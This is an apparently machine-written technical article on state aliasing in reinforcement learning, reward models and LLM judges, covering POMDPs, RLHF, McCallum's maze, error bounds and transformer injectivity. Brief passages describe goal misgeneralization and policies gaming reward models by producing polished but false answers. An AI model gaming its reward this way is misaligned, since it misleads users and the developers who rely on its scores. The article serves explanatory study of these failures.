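# State aliasing as a source of misalignment in learned policies, reward models and LLM judges

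## Background: states, observations and what a learned system can tell apart

State aliasing occurs when a learned system treats two or more distinct situations as the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) gives the example of a robot with a forward-facing camera and a battery charger that may or may not be behind it. The robot should back up if the charger is there and do something else if it isn't. The camera image is identical in both cases, so a robot with a fixed rule from image to action will do the same thing in both and be wrong in one.

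Harmless merging of situations is called abstraction. A self-driving car that ignores the colours of the buildings it passes drives no worse, and it would learn more slowly if it kept track of the colours. Merging causes problems when the merged situations call for different behaviour, or when one is much better than the other.

The problem of state aliasing arose in robotics and small simulated worlds, but it applies to any system that turns an input into a decision. Two such systems, reward models and LLM judges, are now very important in training language models. Reward models score answers, and LLM judges are language models that grade the output of other models.

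### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and a sensible one turns the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward.

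The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) writes it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so once these are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict it.

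The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return for an agent that starts there and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest action value under that policy. Reward and value can differ. For example, a state one step short of a goal may give no reward and still have a high value.

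### What the agent receives and what it keeps

Now suppose someone opens a window. The room cools faster, so it may need heat immediately at 71°F, where it needed none before. The thermostat still receives only the temperature reading, which is now an observation and no longer the full state of the room.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP a set of possible observations and a rule that links states to them. Two states in a POMDP can produce the same observation, whereas in an ordinary MDP each state has its own. When two states share an observation, no learning method can tell the two states apart using only the current observation.

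Past readings may help, though. Ten in a row would show how fast the room is cooling, and so whether the window is open. A policy in a POMDP therefore generally acts on the history of observations and actions. Agents that play Atari games often receive the last few screen images together, which is called frame stacking. Others use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a set of numbers that it updates with each new observation. In theory, the ideal summary of the history is a belief, which gives the probability of each state the world might be in, given that history. Treating beliefs as states turns the problem back into an MDP, although usually one far too large to solve exactly.

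Camera images and long documents contain much more than a decision needs, so modern systems learn an internal representation. Echchahed and Castro describe it as a function φ that turns a sequence of observations into a vector, a list of numbers. A second network takes this vector as input and produces an action or a value. If it has no other input, the system must respond in the same way to any two histories h and h′ with φ(h) = φ(h′), even if the underlying situations are very different.

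Two histories with different vectors can still get the same response, because the second network may ignore the difference. If the vectors are very close but not equal, the second network can in principle separate the situations, but only by reacting strongly to a small change in its input. Echchahed and Castro say that in a good representation, nearby vectors should have similar values, since this helps the agent to generalise. This smoothness also makes situations with nearly equal vectors hard to distinguish.

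Whether a representation keeps enough information depends on what it is for. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to choose a safe action.

### Reward models, human feedback and LLM judges

The thermostat's reward can be written as a one-line formula, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is. Developers of language models therefore ask people to compare answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people choose.

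*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

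The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

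The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a small scoring head. It converts the prompt and answer together into a vector φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those entries. Two answers with the same vector therefore get the same score whatever the weights are. Answers can also tie when their vectors differ, if the differences are in entries with zero weight or cancel out in the sum.

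In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious. A reward for any of these qualities would fit the rater's choice equally well. The reward model can learn which one to score only from further comparisons in which the qualities don't all belong to the same answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Lambert describes three stages. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. In the terms used above, the prompt is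 the state, the whole answer is the action and the score is the reward. There is usually only one step, because the answer does not determine the next prompt.

The last step has a known weakness. The policy may find answers that the reward model scores too highly instead of answers that people would like better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and maximise

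E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is a measure of how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and τ sets the price of moving. As Liu and colleagues note, the penalty discourages large departures and steadies training when the reward model is noisy or wrong. It does not correct the reward model's mistakes. RLHF is today one part of a longer process called post-training, next to imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

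An LLM judge does a similar job with less preparation, since a capable language model grades answers by following written instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. The judge can score a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, pick the better of two answers, or compare an answer with a reference answer. The reference is useful for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Judges are used mainly to evaluate models, but their verdicts can also replace human choices in training, and Lambert treats them as a kind of reward model.

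For a judge, the observation is the prompt. In the baseline setting of *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the judge receives only the user's instruction and two candidate answers. If the quality of an answer depends on something outside the prompt, such as whether the program it describes actually ran, the judge has to infer that from the answer or from what it learned in training. When it cannot, a true report and a false one may look alike to it, much as the two positions of the charger do to the robot.

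### Misalignment as opposed to incompetence

A system is misaligned, in the sense relevant to state aliasing, when it behaves competently but serves an end other than the one its designers intended. A system that merely fails is incompetent. Ordinary testing tends to reveal incompetence, but a misaligned system may do well on every measure its developers check.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) separates the two in an experiment. An agent has to steer a hidden automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, into one of its accepting states. The agent receives every symbol the automaton emits, and these symbols determine the automaton's state, so an agent with a good enough memory could always work out the state. The experimenters measure the agent's reward and, separately, whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, can read the automaton's state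 from the agent's network. With weak training, the agent was simply incompetent. It earned no more reward than random play, and the probe did no better than chance.

The more worrying agent earns its reward in training through a shortcut, without learning the underlying machine, and fails once the task gets longer or noisier. *When Does Reward Teach State?* calls this a form of goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent learned a goal that agreed with the intended one in training but differs from it later. However, an agent that fails on a longer task may just lack the ability to do it. Before calling it misaligned, we would want evidence that it still acts skilfully towards some goal.

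State aliasing can make a system incompetent or misaligned, depending on whether merging the states leaves it something else to get good at. The robot that misses its charger is incompetent. It ends up with a flat battery, which serves no purpose. Misalignment can arise when a reward model gives the same score to a true answer and an equally polished false one. A language model trained on that score gets no extra reward for being right, but it can still raise its score by being more polished, and it may become very good at that.

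### From perceptual aliasing to state aliasing

State aliasing was originally called "perceptual aliasing". The usual reference for that term is *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991), although Whitehead and Ballard had already used it a year earlier in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moved blocks, and they deliberately restricted its perception. It had two movable markers, each of which registered a few features of one object, such as its colour and the number of blocks on top of it. It received only coarse signals about everything else, such as whether the scene contained anything red. Two different arrangements of blocks could therefore produce the same 20-bit input.

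Whitehead and Ballard used the term both when one internal state could represent several states of the world and when one state of the world could produce several internal states, depending on where the markers were. Later authors mostly kept the first meaning. The second case can lead to the opposite error, splitting, in which a system behaves differently in situations that it should treat alike.

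Whitehead and Ballard also showed that merging states can make an agent abandon a policy that is already optimal. In a corridor with positions 0 to 6 and a reward of 5,000 for reaching the goal at the far end, the best policy is always to move right. Positions 2 and 5 look the same to the agent, so it learns a single value for both, which is too high for position 2 and too low for position 5. From position 3, a step back leads straight into this merged state, while a step forward leads to position 4, which is still one move away from it. Discounting therefore makes position 4 look worse, and the agent learns to turn back. When Whitehead and Ballard started their system with the optimal policy, it moved away from that policy. They argued that such a system keeps switching between policies and never settles.

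A year later, Chrisman addressed the problem by having the agent also learn a predictive model to keep track of things out of view. McCallum used short-term memory in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*. The paper treats hidden state, where the next action depends on something the sensors miss, as a case of perceptual aliasing, and notes that an agent with a memory can still have this problem if it keeps too little. McCallum's method stored raw experience and looked up past moments that were preceded by similar experience. On Chrisman's own test task, docking a simulated spaceship, it found a good though not quite optimal policy in under 1,000 steps, while Chrisman's method took almost 8,000. In a later thesis, McCallum used a small maze to show that the distinctions an agent needs to carry out the best policy may not be enough to learn it.

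In all of this work, the aliasing began with what the agent perceived or remembered. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) applied the term to recurrent networks that received the true state at every step. Training still led some of these networks to give two different states almost the same internal vector.

Current usage covers both. Wang and colleagues use "state aliasing" for cases where the internal state fails to distinguish different physical situations, whether because the observation was insufficient, the model compressed away a critical feature, or it did not use the history properly. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) applies the term to multi-step reasoning, where two contexts are aliased if the system extracts the same state from both. This last definition requires identical states. El Asri and Trischler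 measured a weaker condition, in which the distance between vectors shrank towards zero, and a network may still be able to recover from that.

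## When merging does harm, and how much

Some merging is necessary, because a system that never merged situations would have to learn each one from scratch. To tell which merges do harm, we can describe any kind of representation with the map φ. The value φ(s) in situation s might be a sensor reading, a vector inside a network or a label such as "facing north". A merged class is the set of all situations that φ sends to the same value. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) also allows for some randomness in the map, and defines two states as aliased when the representation gives both the same distribution of values.

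### Five grades of merging

Whether states can be merged safely depends on what they have in common. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five grades of merging, from the strictest to the loosest. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the results and covers reusing abstractions across tasks.

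The results cover two ways of finding a policy. In planning, the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities of the merged problem and computes the best policy from them. In Q-learning, the agent estimates action values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

| What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
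|---|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the chance of reaching each merged class | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | May never converge, but the actions it rates highest are optimal |
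| The best action only | Can find a worse policy | Can converge to a worse policy |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world. The agent has a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. Advancing the counter always costs 1, so its reading never matters. The cost of changing the colour rises with the current colour number, so a rule that preserves the value of every action must track colour. But changing the colour is never the best action, so a rule that preserves only the best action and its value can ignore it.

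The loosest rule also drops Y, because the best action depends on X alone. But Y still affects how much reward the agent can expect, and an agent that plans using only X ends up with a worse policy, even though knowing X is enough to act perfectly.

### McCallum's maze

The maze that McCallum used in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* makes the reason easier to see. It has three junctions. The agent starts at junction x₃, facing south. A right turn takes it to x₁ and a left turn takes it to x₂, along a slightly longer corridor. It arrives at either one facing north, and whichever way it turns next, it ends up back at x₃. The rewards combine a cost for distance with a bonus or penalty at the far end. El Asri and Trischler list them as follows:

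| Junction | Turn right | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | −0.5 (to x₁) | −0.7 (to x₂) |
| x₁ | 0.7 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1.3 |

Turning left then right earns −0.7 + 1 = 0.3, and turning right twice earns −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2. The other two routes lose reward, so the best policy is to turn left at x₃ and right at x₂.

Now suppose the agent's only sensor is a compass that shows whether it is facing north. The compass merges x₁ and x₂, which looks harmless because a right turn is best at both. The agent could still follow the best policy by turning right when it faces north and left when it faces south.

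It won't learn to do so by the usual method. The agent keeps one estimate for turning right while facing north, which mixes its experiences at both junctions. If it has visited them equally often, the estimate is (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85. At x₃, it therefore values a right turn at −0.5 + 0.85 = 0.35 and a left turn at −0.7 + 0.85 = 0.15. It turns right and gets 0.2 instead of the estimated 0.35.

Visiting the junctions in other proportions would change the average m, but the agent would still choose x₁, because −0.5 + m is larger than −0.7 + m for any m. The better choice is x₂, because it is worth 0.3 more than x₁ and the penalty for reaching it is only 0.2 larger. Merging the junctions removes the 0.3 difference from the agent's calculation.

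So merging can do harm even when the merged situations have the same best action. The agent makes its mistake at x₃, a junction it can recognise, because it can't tell which of the two places beyond it is better. For this to happen, the merged states must differ in value, and the better one must be slightly harder to reach. McCallum thought these conditions were likely enough to occur together in practice. In the maze, a second sensor that detects a dead end to the agent's left would fix the problem.

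McCallum therefore proposed merging states only if they have the same best action and the same value, which is the fourth grade in the table above. His thesis contains no proof that this is enough to learn the best policy. Later results by Li and colleagues largely supply that proof, although Q-learning may keep changing its estimates forever.

The learning method also matters. An agent that credited the turn at x₃ with the total reward for the round trip would record 0.3 for left and 0.2 for right, and choose correctly. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* describes the same weakness in TD(0), a method that estimates each state's value from its immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. In their example, two situations lead into the same merged class, but only one of them reliably leads to a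 reward of 2 a step later. TD(0) gives both the same value, while methods that look several steps ahead give the reliable one a higher value. Crediting the whole trip doesn't always work, though. Some of the recurrent networks that El Asri and Trischler trained this way on McCallum's maze still settled on the worse route.

### The cost of one action for two situations

The harm from merging is easier to calculate when the merged situations call for different actions and the choice doesn't affect what happens later. For example, suppose a robot moves sealed boxes, one in a thousand of which contains glass, and the robot can't detect which. Handling an ordinary box gently wastes time, which counts as a loss of 1, while handling a box of glass roughly breaks the glass, which counts as a loss of 100.

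The robot has to treat all the boxes the same way. If it handles them all gently, it loses 1 on 99.9% of them, for an average loss of 0.999 per box. If it handles them all roughly, it loses 100 on 0.1% of them, for an average loss of 0.1 per box, so it does better by handling them roughly.

In general, let p be the probability of the rare situation. Let L_common be the loss from using the wrong action in the common situation, and L_rare the loss from using the wrong action in the rare one. The lowest average cost with a single action is

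min{(1 − p) · L_common, p · L_rare}.

With losses of 1 and 100 and p = 0.001, the expected loss is 0.1 per box, and the action with the lower expected loss changes once p rises above 1/101. A robot that could recognise glass would lose nothing, so a perfect label would be worth at most 0.1 per box. The formula assumes only two actions. A third, such as moderate care, might have a lower expected loss than either.

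The average loss of 0.1 per box comes from losing 100 on every box of glass. The robot chooses the right action 99.9% of the time, and a test on 1,000 random boxes has a 37% chance of including no glass. More training won't help, because handling every box roughly is already the best policy for a robot that can't tell the boxes apart.

The loss can also be large on average. Rakelly and colleagues describe a four-state problem in which two states need different actions to reach the reward. Planning with a representation that merges them earns a return of 0.5, when the best possible is 1. The merged representation still maximizes a common training objective, which measures how much the current representation reveals about the next one but does not include the action.

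### A lower bound on the worst error

Many systems output a number, such as a steering angle or a score, and can be wrong by a little or a lot. When any such system merges several situations into one class, its error in at least one of them is at least half the largest difference between their correct responses.

To prove it, take two situations in the class whose correct responses are a₁ and a₂, a distance Δ apart. The system gives the same response r in both. Its errors are e₁, the distance from r to a₁, and e₂, the distance from r to a₂. Going from a₁ to a₂ by way of r can't be shorter than going directly, so

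Δ ≤ e₁ + e₂.

At least one of the two errors must therefore be Δ/2 or more. Choosing the pair with the largest Δ gives the bound.

Suppose a car should steer to −10° in one situation and 30° in another, but can't distinguish the two. Any single angle is at least 20° off in one of them, and 10° is exactly 20° off in both.

A car trained to minimise its average error may do much worse than the minimum in the rare situation. If the second situation occurs one time in a thousand and training minimises the mean squared error, the car learns to steer to the weighted average, −9.96°. It is then 0.04° off in the common situation and 39.96° off in the rare one. The mean squared error, p(1 − p)Δ², is still only about 1.6, which is a root-mean-square error of about 1.3°.

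The bound measures how far a response is from the correct one, which isn't always a good guide to harm. If a car could pass a tree on the left in one situation and on the right in the other, the response halfway between would drive it into the tree. In such cases we need the actual losses, as in the example of the boxes.

The proof assumes only that the response is the same in both situations, so it holds whether the distinction was lost at the input, in the representation or in use.

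### Situations that are nearly merged

Networks often represent two different situations with nearly identical vectors. If a policy's response changes only gradually as the vector changes, the policy may not be able to respond differently enough to the two situations.

In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse this case, which they call soft aliasing, for robots that fold laundry and assemble objects. Two moments in such a task can look much the same on camera but require different actions. For instance, the robot may need to keep hold of a garment at one moment, and to open its gripper and try again at the other.

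They assume that the policy is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the vector by a distance ε changes the response by at most Lε. If the correct responses are Δ apart, then

worst error ≥ ½ · max(0, Δ − Lε).

This proof adds one step to the previous proof. We go from the first correct response to the policy's first response (a distance of e₁), then to the policy's second response (at most Lε), then to the second correct response (e₂). The whole path must be at least Δ long, so e₁ + e₂ ≥ Δ − Lε. When ε = 0, this is the half-difference bound again. The robot's policy produces a distribution over sequences of movements, so Yu and colleagues measure Δ with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

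In the steering example, Δ is 40°. If L is 100° per unit and the vectors are 0.1 apart, the response can change by only 10°, so the car must be at least 15° off in one of the situations. The bound falls to zero once the vectors are 0.4 apart. A larger L would also lower the bound, but it would let the policy react more to noise. At L = 400, noise of 0.01 in the vector could move the steering by up to 4°.

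Yu and colleagues instead increased the distance by giving the policy its recent estimates of how well the task was going. If two moments differ by 0.1 in what the robot observes and by 0.4 in these estimates, the combined distance is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41, which is enough for the car above. Across three real tasks, adding the estimates raised the success rate by an average of 29.4 percentage points. That fits the theory, although the estimates may also have helped in other ways.

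A bound of zero only means that smoothness doesn't rule out correct behaviour. The system may still fail to learn it. If two vectors are far apart but the policy doesn't respond to the difference, the error can be as large as if the vectors were identical.

Two situations can also be close in value, which is different from having similar vectors. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that merging only identical situations helps little when no two are exactly alike. They study merging similar states, with a limit on how much value the agent can lose.

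Suppose the optimal value of each action differs by at most δ between merged states. Averaging these values introduces an error of at most δ. The error feeds into the estimates for earlier states, shrinking by the discount factor γ each time, so an estimate can be off by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action and underrate another by this much, and may repeat the mistake at every step. Its total loss is then at most 2δ/(1 − γ)².

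With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200δ, which is often far larger than the actual loss. In McCallum's maze, δ is 0.3, so the bound is 60, but an agent that takes the worse route forever loses only about 0.37.

### When randomising helps

Merging states that differ greatly in value can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Singh and colleagues show this with two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while B gives −1 and leaves it in place. In the second state, B gives 1 and moves the agent back to the first, while A gives −1 and leaves it in place.

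An agent that could tell the two states apart would earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that can't tell them apart and always takes the same action earns 1 at most once. It then stays in the state where that action is wrong and loses 1 at every step, so its discounted total is at best 1 − 9 = −8. The gap between the two totals is at least 18, and it scales in proportion to the payoffs.

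An agent that picks A with probability 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0 at every step, which beats any fixed action when γ is above 0.5. More generally, an agent that picks A with probability q spends a fraction 1 − q of its time in the first state and q in the second, and its long-run average payoff is −(2q − 1)². This is −1 for a fixed action and 0 for q = 0.5.

Randomising helps here because it gets the agent out of the state where its usual action fails. It wouldn't help the robot with the boxes, because the choice it makes for one box has no effect on the next. If the robot were sometimes rough and sometimes gentle, its expected loss would be an average of the losses from always being rough and always being gentle, which can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

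Even in the two-state problem, tossing a coin is a poor substitute for knowing the state. An agent that alternates between A and B earns at least −1 + 9 = 8, but it has to remember its last action. McCallum objects that the chance of guessing a whole sequence correctly falls quickly as the number of merged states grows. With ten merged junctions and a coin toss at each, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Guessing may be unacceptable anyway where a wrong action is dangerous.

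Policies without memory can still do fairly well in many problems with merged states, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Q-learning often does badly on these problems, and methods that focus more directly on total reward often do much better.

### Splitting, the opposite error

A system that never merged anything would avoid all of these problems, but it might split situations it should treat alike. The half-difference bound also applies to wrongful splits. If two answers deserve the same score and a system gives them 4 and 8, at least one score is off by 2 or more, whatever the right score is.

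Splitting also makes learning slower, because experience in one situation no longer helps in the other. *When Do Differences Matter?* explains that an agent that distinguishes every state can learn only in very small worlds, while an agent that groups states needing different behaviour can't learn the task at all. McCallum points out that an agent can have both problems at once, keeping track of many irrelevant details but missing the one that matters. Remembering a fixed number of past observations can easily cause this. If there are 16 possible observations, a memory of the last three has 4,096 possible contents, and the crucial observation may have come four steps ago.

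How finely a system should divide situations depends partly on how much data it has. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* derives an exact rule for a type of linear regression, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose that we want to estimate two quantities that differ by d, and have n noisy measurements of each, with variance σ². Separate averages have an expected squared error of σ²/n. Pooling all the measurements reduces the error from noise to σ²/(2n), but the pooled estimate is centred halfway between the two quantities, which adds d²/4. Pooling is therefore better when

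d² < 2σ²/n.

If d = 1 and σ = 5, it is better to pool with fewer than 50 measurements of each quantity and to keep them separate with more than 50. Moving each separate average part of the way towards the pooled one is better than either, and with exactly 50 measurements it is best to move it halfway. In practice, we don't know d and have to estimate it from the same limited data.

Merging can make estimates more accurate on average but make the final output worse. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* gives an example with three quantities whose true values are ½, −1 and ½. The final output is the first minus twice the second plus the third, which should be 3. If each estimate has a variance of 1, pooling all three lowers their average squared error from 1 to 5/6. But three equal estimates always cancel out in the final sum, so the output is 0 and its squared error is 9, compared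 with 6 for separate estimates. As in McCallum's maze, merging removes a difference that a later calculation depends on.

One way to avoid both errors is to start with few distinctions and add more only where they help to predict reward. McCallum's method records how much reward follows each visit to a state, with separate records for each action and for each state the agent came from. If the confidence intervals for two origins don't overlap, the method splits the state so that the agent can treat the two cases differently. This worked in a small maze, with and without noise. The method has trouble when the agent needs to remember several steps, because the first split may bring no visible benefit until the method has made the others.

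## Three places a distinction can be lost: input, representation and use

The half-difference bound holds wherever a system loses the distinction between two situations, but the remedy depends on where the loss occurs. Adding a rear-facing camera would let Chrisman's robot find its charger, but it wouldn't help a robot that already has one and doesn't use its images.

A language model that counts the words in a list can fail in any of three places. Suppose a user pastes 12 words into a chat program that passes only the first ten to the model. A list of 11 words with the same first ten would then give the model the same text. The distinction between the two lists is *lost at the input*, because the information that separates them never reaches the model.

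A distinction is *lost in the representation* when the information reaches the system but can no longer be recovered from the system's internal state. For example, if a list repeats the digit 1 about 50 times, adding one more can change the model's final internal vector so little that rounding may erase the change.

A distinction is *lost in use* when the internal state carries it but the output doesn't depend on it as it should. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how many times it appeared. The model answered 8, even though a probe could recover the correct count from the model's internal state at every layer after the initial embedding.

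### What later processing can't restore

A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on what a system can do about a loss at the input. If Y depends on X, and a system computes Z from Y alone, then Z can't carry more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down the other. In other words, no skill inside a system recovers what its input lacks.

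A larger network or more training therefore won't help the robot with the forward-facing camera. Turning round, asking someone or remembering where it last saw the charger could help, because each gives the robot more input.

The inequality also applies inside a system, so a later layer can't restore what an earlier layer dropped unless the information reaches it by another route. Language models often have such a route, because they keep a vector for every earlier word and can use all these vectors to produce the next word.

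However, processing can make information easier to use. A photo of a page contains all the words on it, but a typed copy is much easier to search. Likewise, an internal state can contain a distinction in a form that the system's next step can't use.

### Do language models merge anything?

Language models may never lose a distinction in the representation. Most of them are decoder-only transformers, which split a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token at each layer, using only that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final-layer vector. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this vector almost surely differs between two different prompts.

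The proof starts with any two different prompts. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final vectors when the model has parameters θ. The model consists of smooth operations such as sums, products and exponentials, so h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.

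To rule out the first possibility, we need only one choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, the parameters can pass that token's own vector through the network. If they differ earlier, an attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, can focus on the first token that differs. So h isn't zero everywhere, and the set of parameters that make the two prompts collide has zero volume.

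Developers start training from random parameters, and a random point has no chance of landing exactly on the thin set where two given prompts collide. This is true of all pairs at once because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. Each step of gradient descent stretches and bends the parameter space but doesn't flatten a region with volume onto the thin set, so the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps.

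Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of six models and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart in the last layer, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs in each of two models, again finding no collisions.

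*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from internal vectors to next-token probabilities, which also differ, almost surely, for any two distinct prompts. If merging required exact equality, a language model that always gave the same wrong answer to two questions would not count as having merged them, because its probabilities would still differ slightly.

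### Assumptions and exceptions

The theorem is about different prompts, so it doesn't apply to distinctions lost at the input. It also assumes exact real numbers, smooth components and training steps of limited size. The theorem fails for some deliberately constructed models. For example, if a model gives two tokens the same starting vector, it can't distinguish prompts that differ only in those tokens.

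Real models don't use exact numbers. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that a computer stores parameters on a finite grid, where the argument about volume doesn't strictly apply. Quantization makes the grid coarser by storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time.

The effect of rounding depends on which numbers developers round. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the parameters of several models to as few as 4 bits and still found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the internal vectors instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. This makes sense because a model with rounded parameters can still produce vectors that differ slightly, while rounding the vectors removes those small differences.

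### Long sequences and finite precision

A year before the theorem, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved a result in *Transformers need glasses!* that seems to contradict it. They compare a sequence of tokens with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequences get longer, their final vectors get arbitrarily close. They call this representational collapse.

Attention computes a weighted average over the tokens, so one more copy of a digit hardly changes the result when there are already many copies. The proof also assumes that information about the distance between two tokens fades as the distance grows, since otherwise the model could use position to tell the sequences apart.

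The computer then rounds the result. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose the model spreads its attention evenly, and one entry of the final vector is 1 plus the weight on a single marker token. The entry should be 1 + 1/49 ≈ 1.0204 with 49 tokens and 1.0200 with 50, but bfloat16 stores both as 1.0234.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the 1s in a string of 1s, then added another 1 and compared the vectors for the two strings. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision. When the digits varied, the vectors converged more slowly as the string grew. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

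Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a much larger model, for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. At around 300 digits, it began to answer "one". A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, which might suggest that the zero was still available somewhere in the network. But the right answer was always zero, so the hint may just have made the model more likely to answer zero. The researchers did not look at Gemini's internal vectors, so this test can't show where it lost the zero.

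### A definition that survives both results

The two results are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the distance between two final vectors is almost surely greater than zero, while Barbero and colleagues prove that it can become as small as we like. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … has both properties. The collision tests used ordinary text and computer code, so they are unlikely to have included pairs of long strings that repeat the same digit and differ in length by one.

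Whether two vectors stay distinguishable depends on how far apart they are compared with the errors that affect them. Suppose rounding or other noise can move each vector by up to ε. If the vectors are more than 2ε apart, they will always remain different. If they are 2ε apart or less, the noise can move both to their midpoint, and no later step can separate them. Von Strauss proves that half the distance between the vectors is the exact limit for the noise. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) derives the same condition for neighbouring counts in a simplified model of a system that counts objects in images. As in the steering example, a system sensitive enough to detect a very small difference also reacts more to noise.

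Whether a distinction is recoverable also depends on what is trying to recover it. With exact vectors and enough computing time, almost nothing is lost. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovered 20-token prompts from the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the vectors for every position in the prompt, and it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the stored vector. Ordinary output layers do no such search. But if we counted only the distinctions that the system's own output layer picks up, every unused distinction would count as missing, and we could not tell loss in the representation from loss in use.

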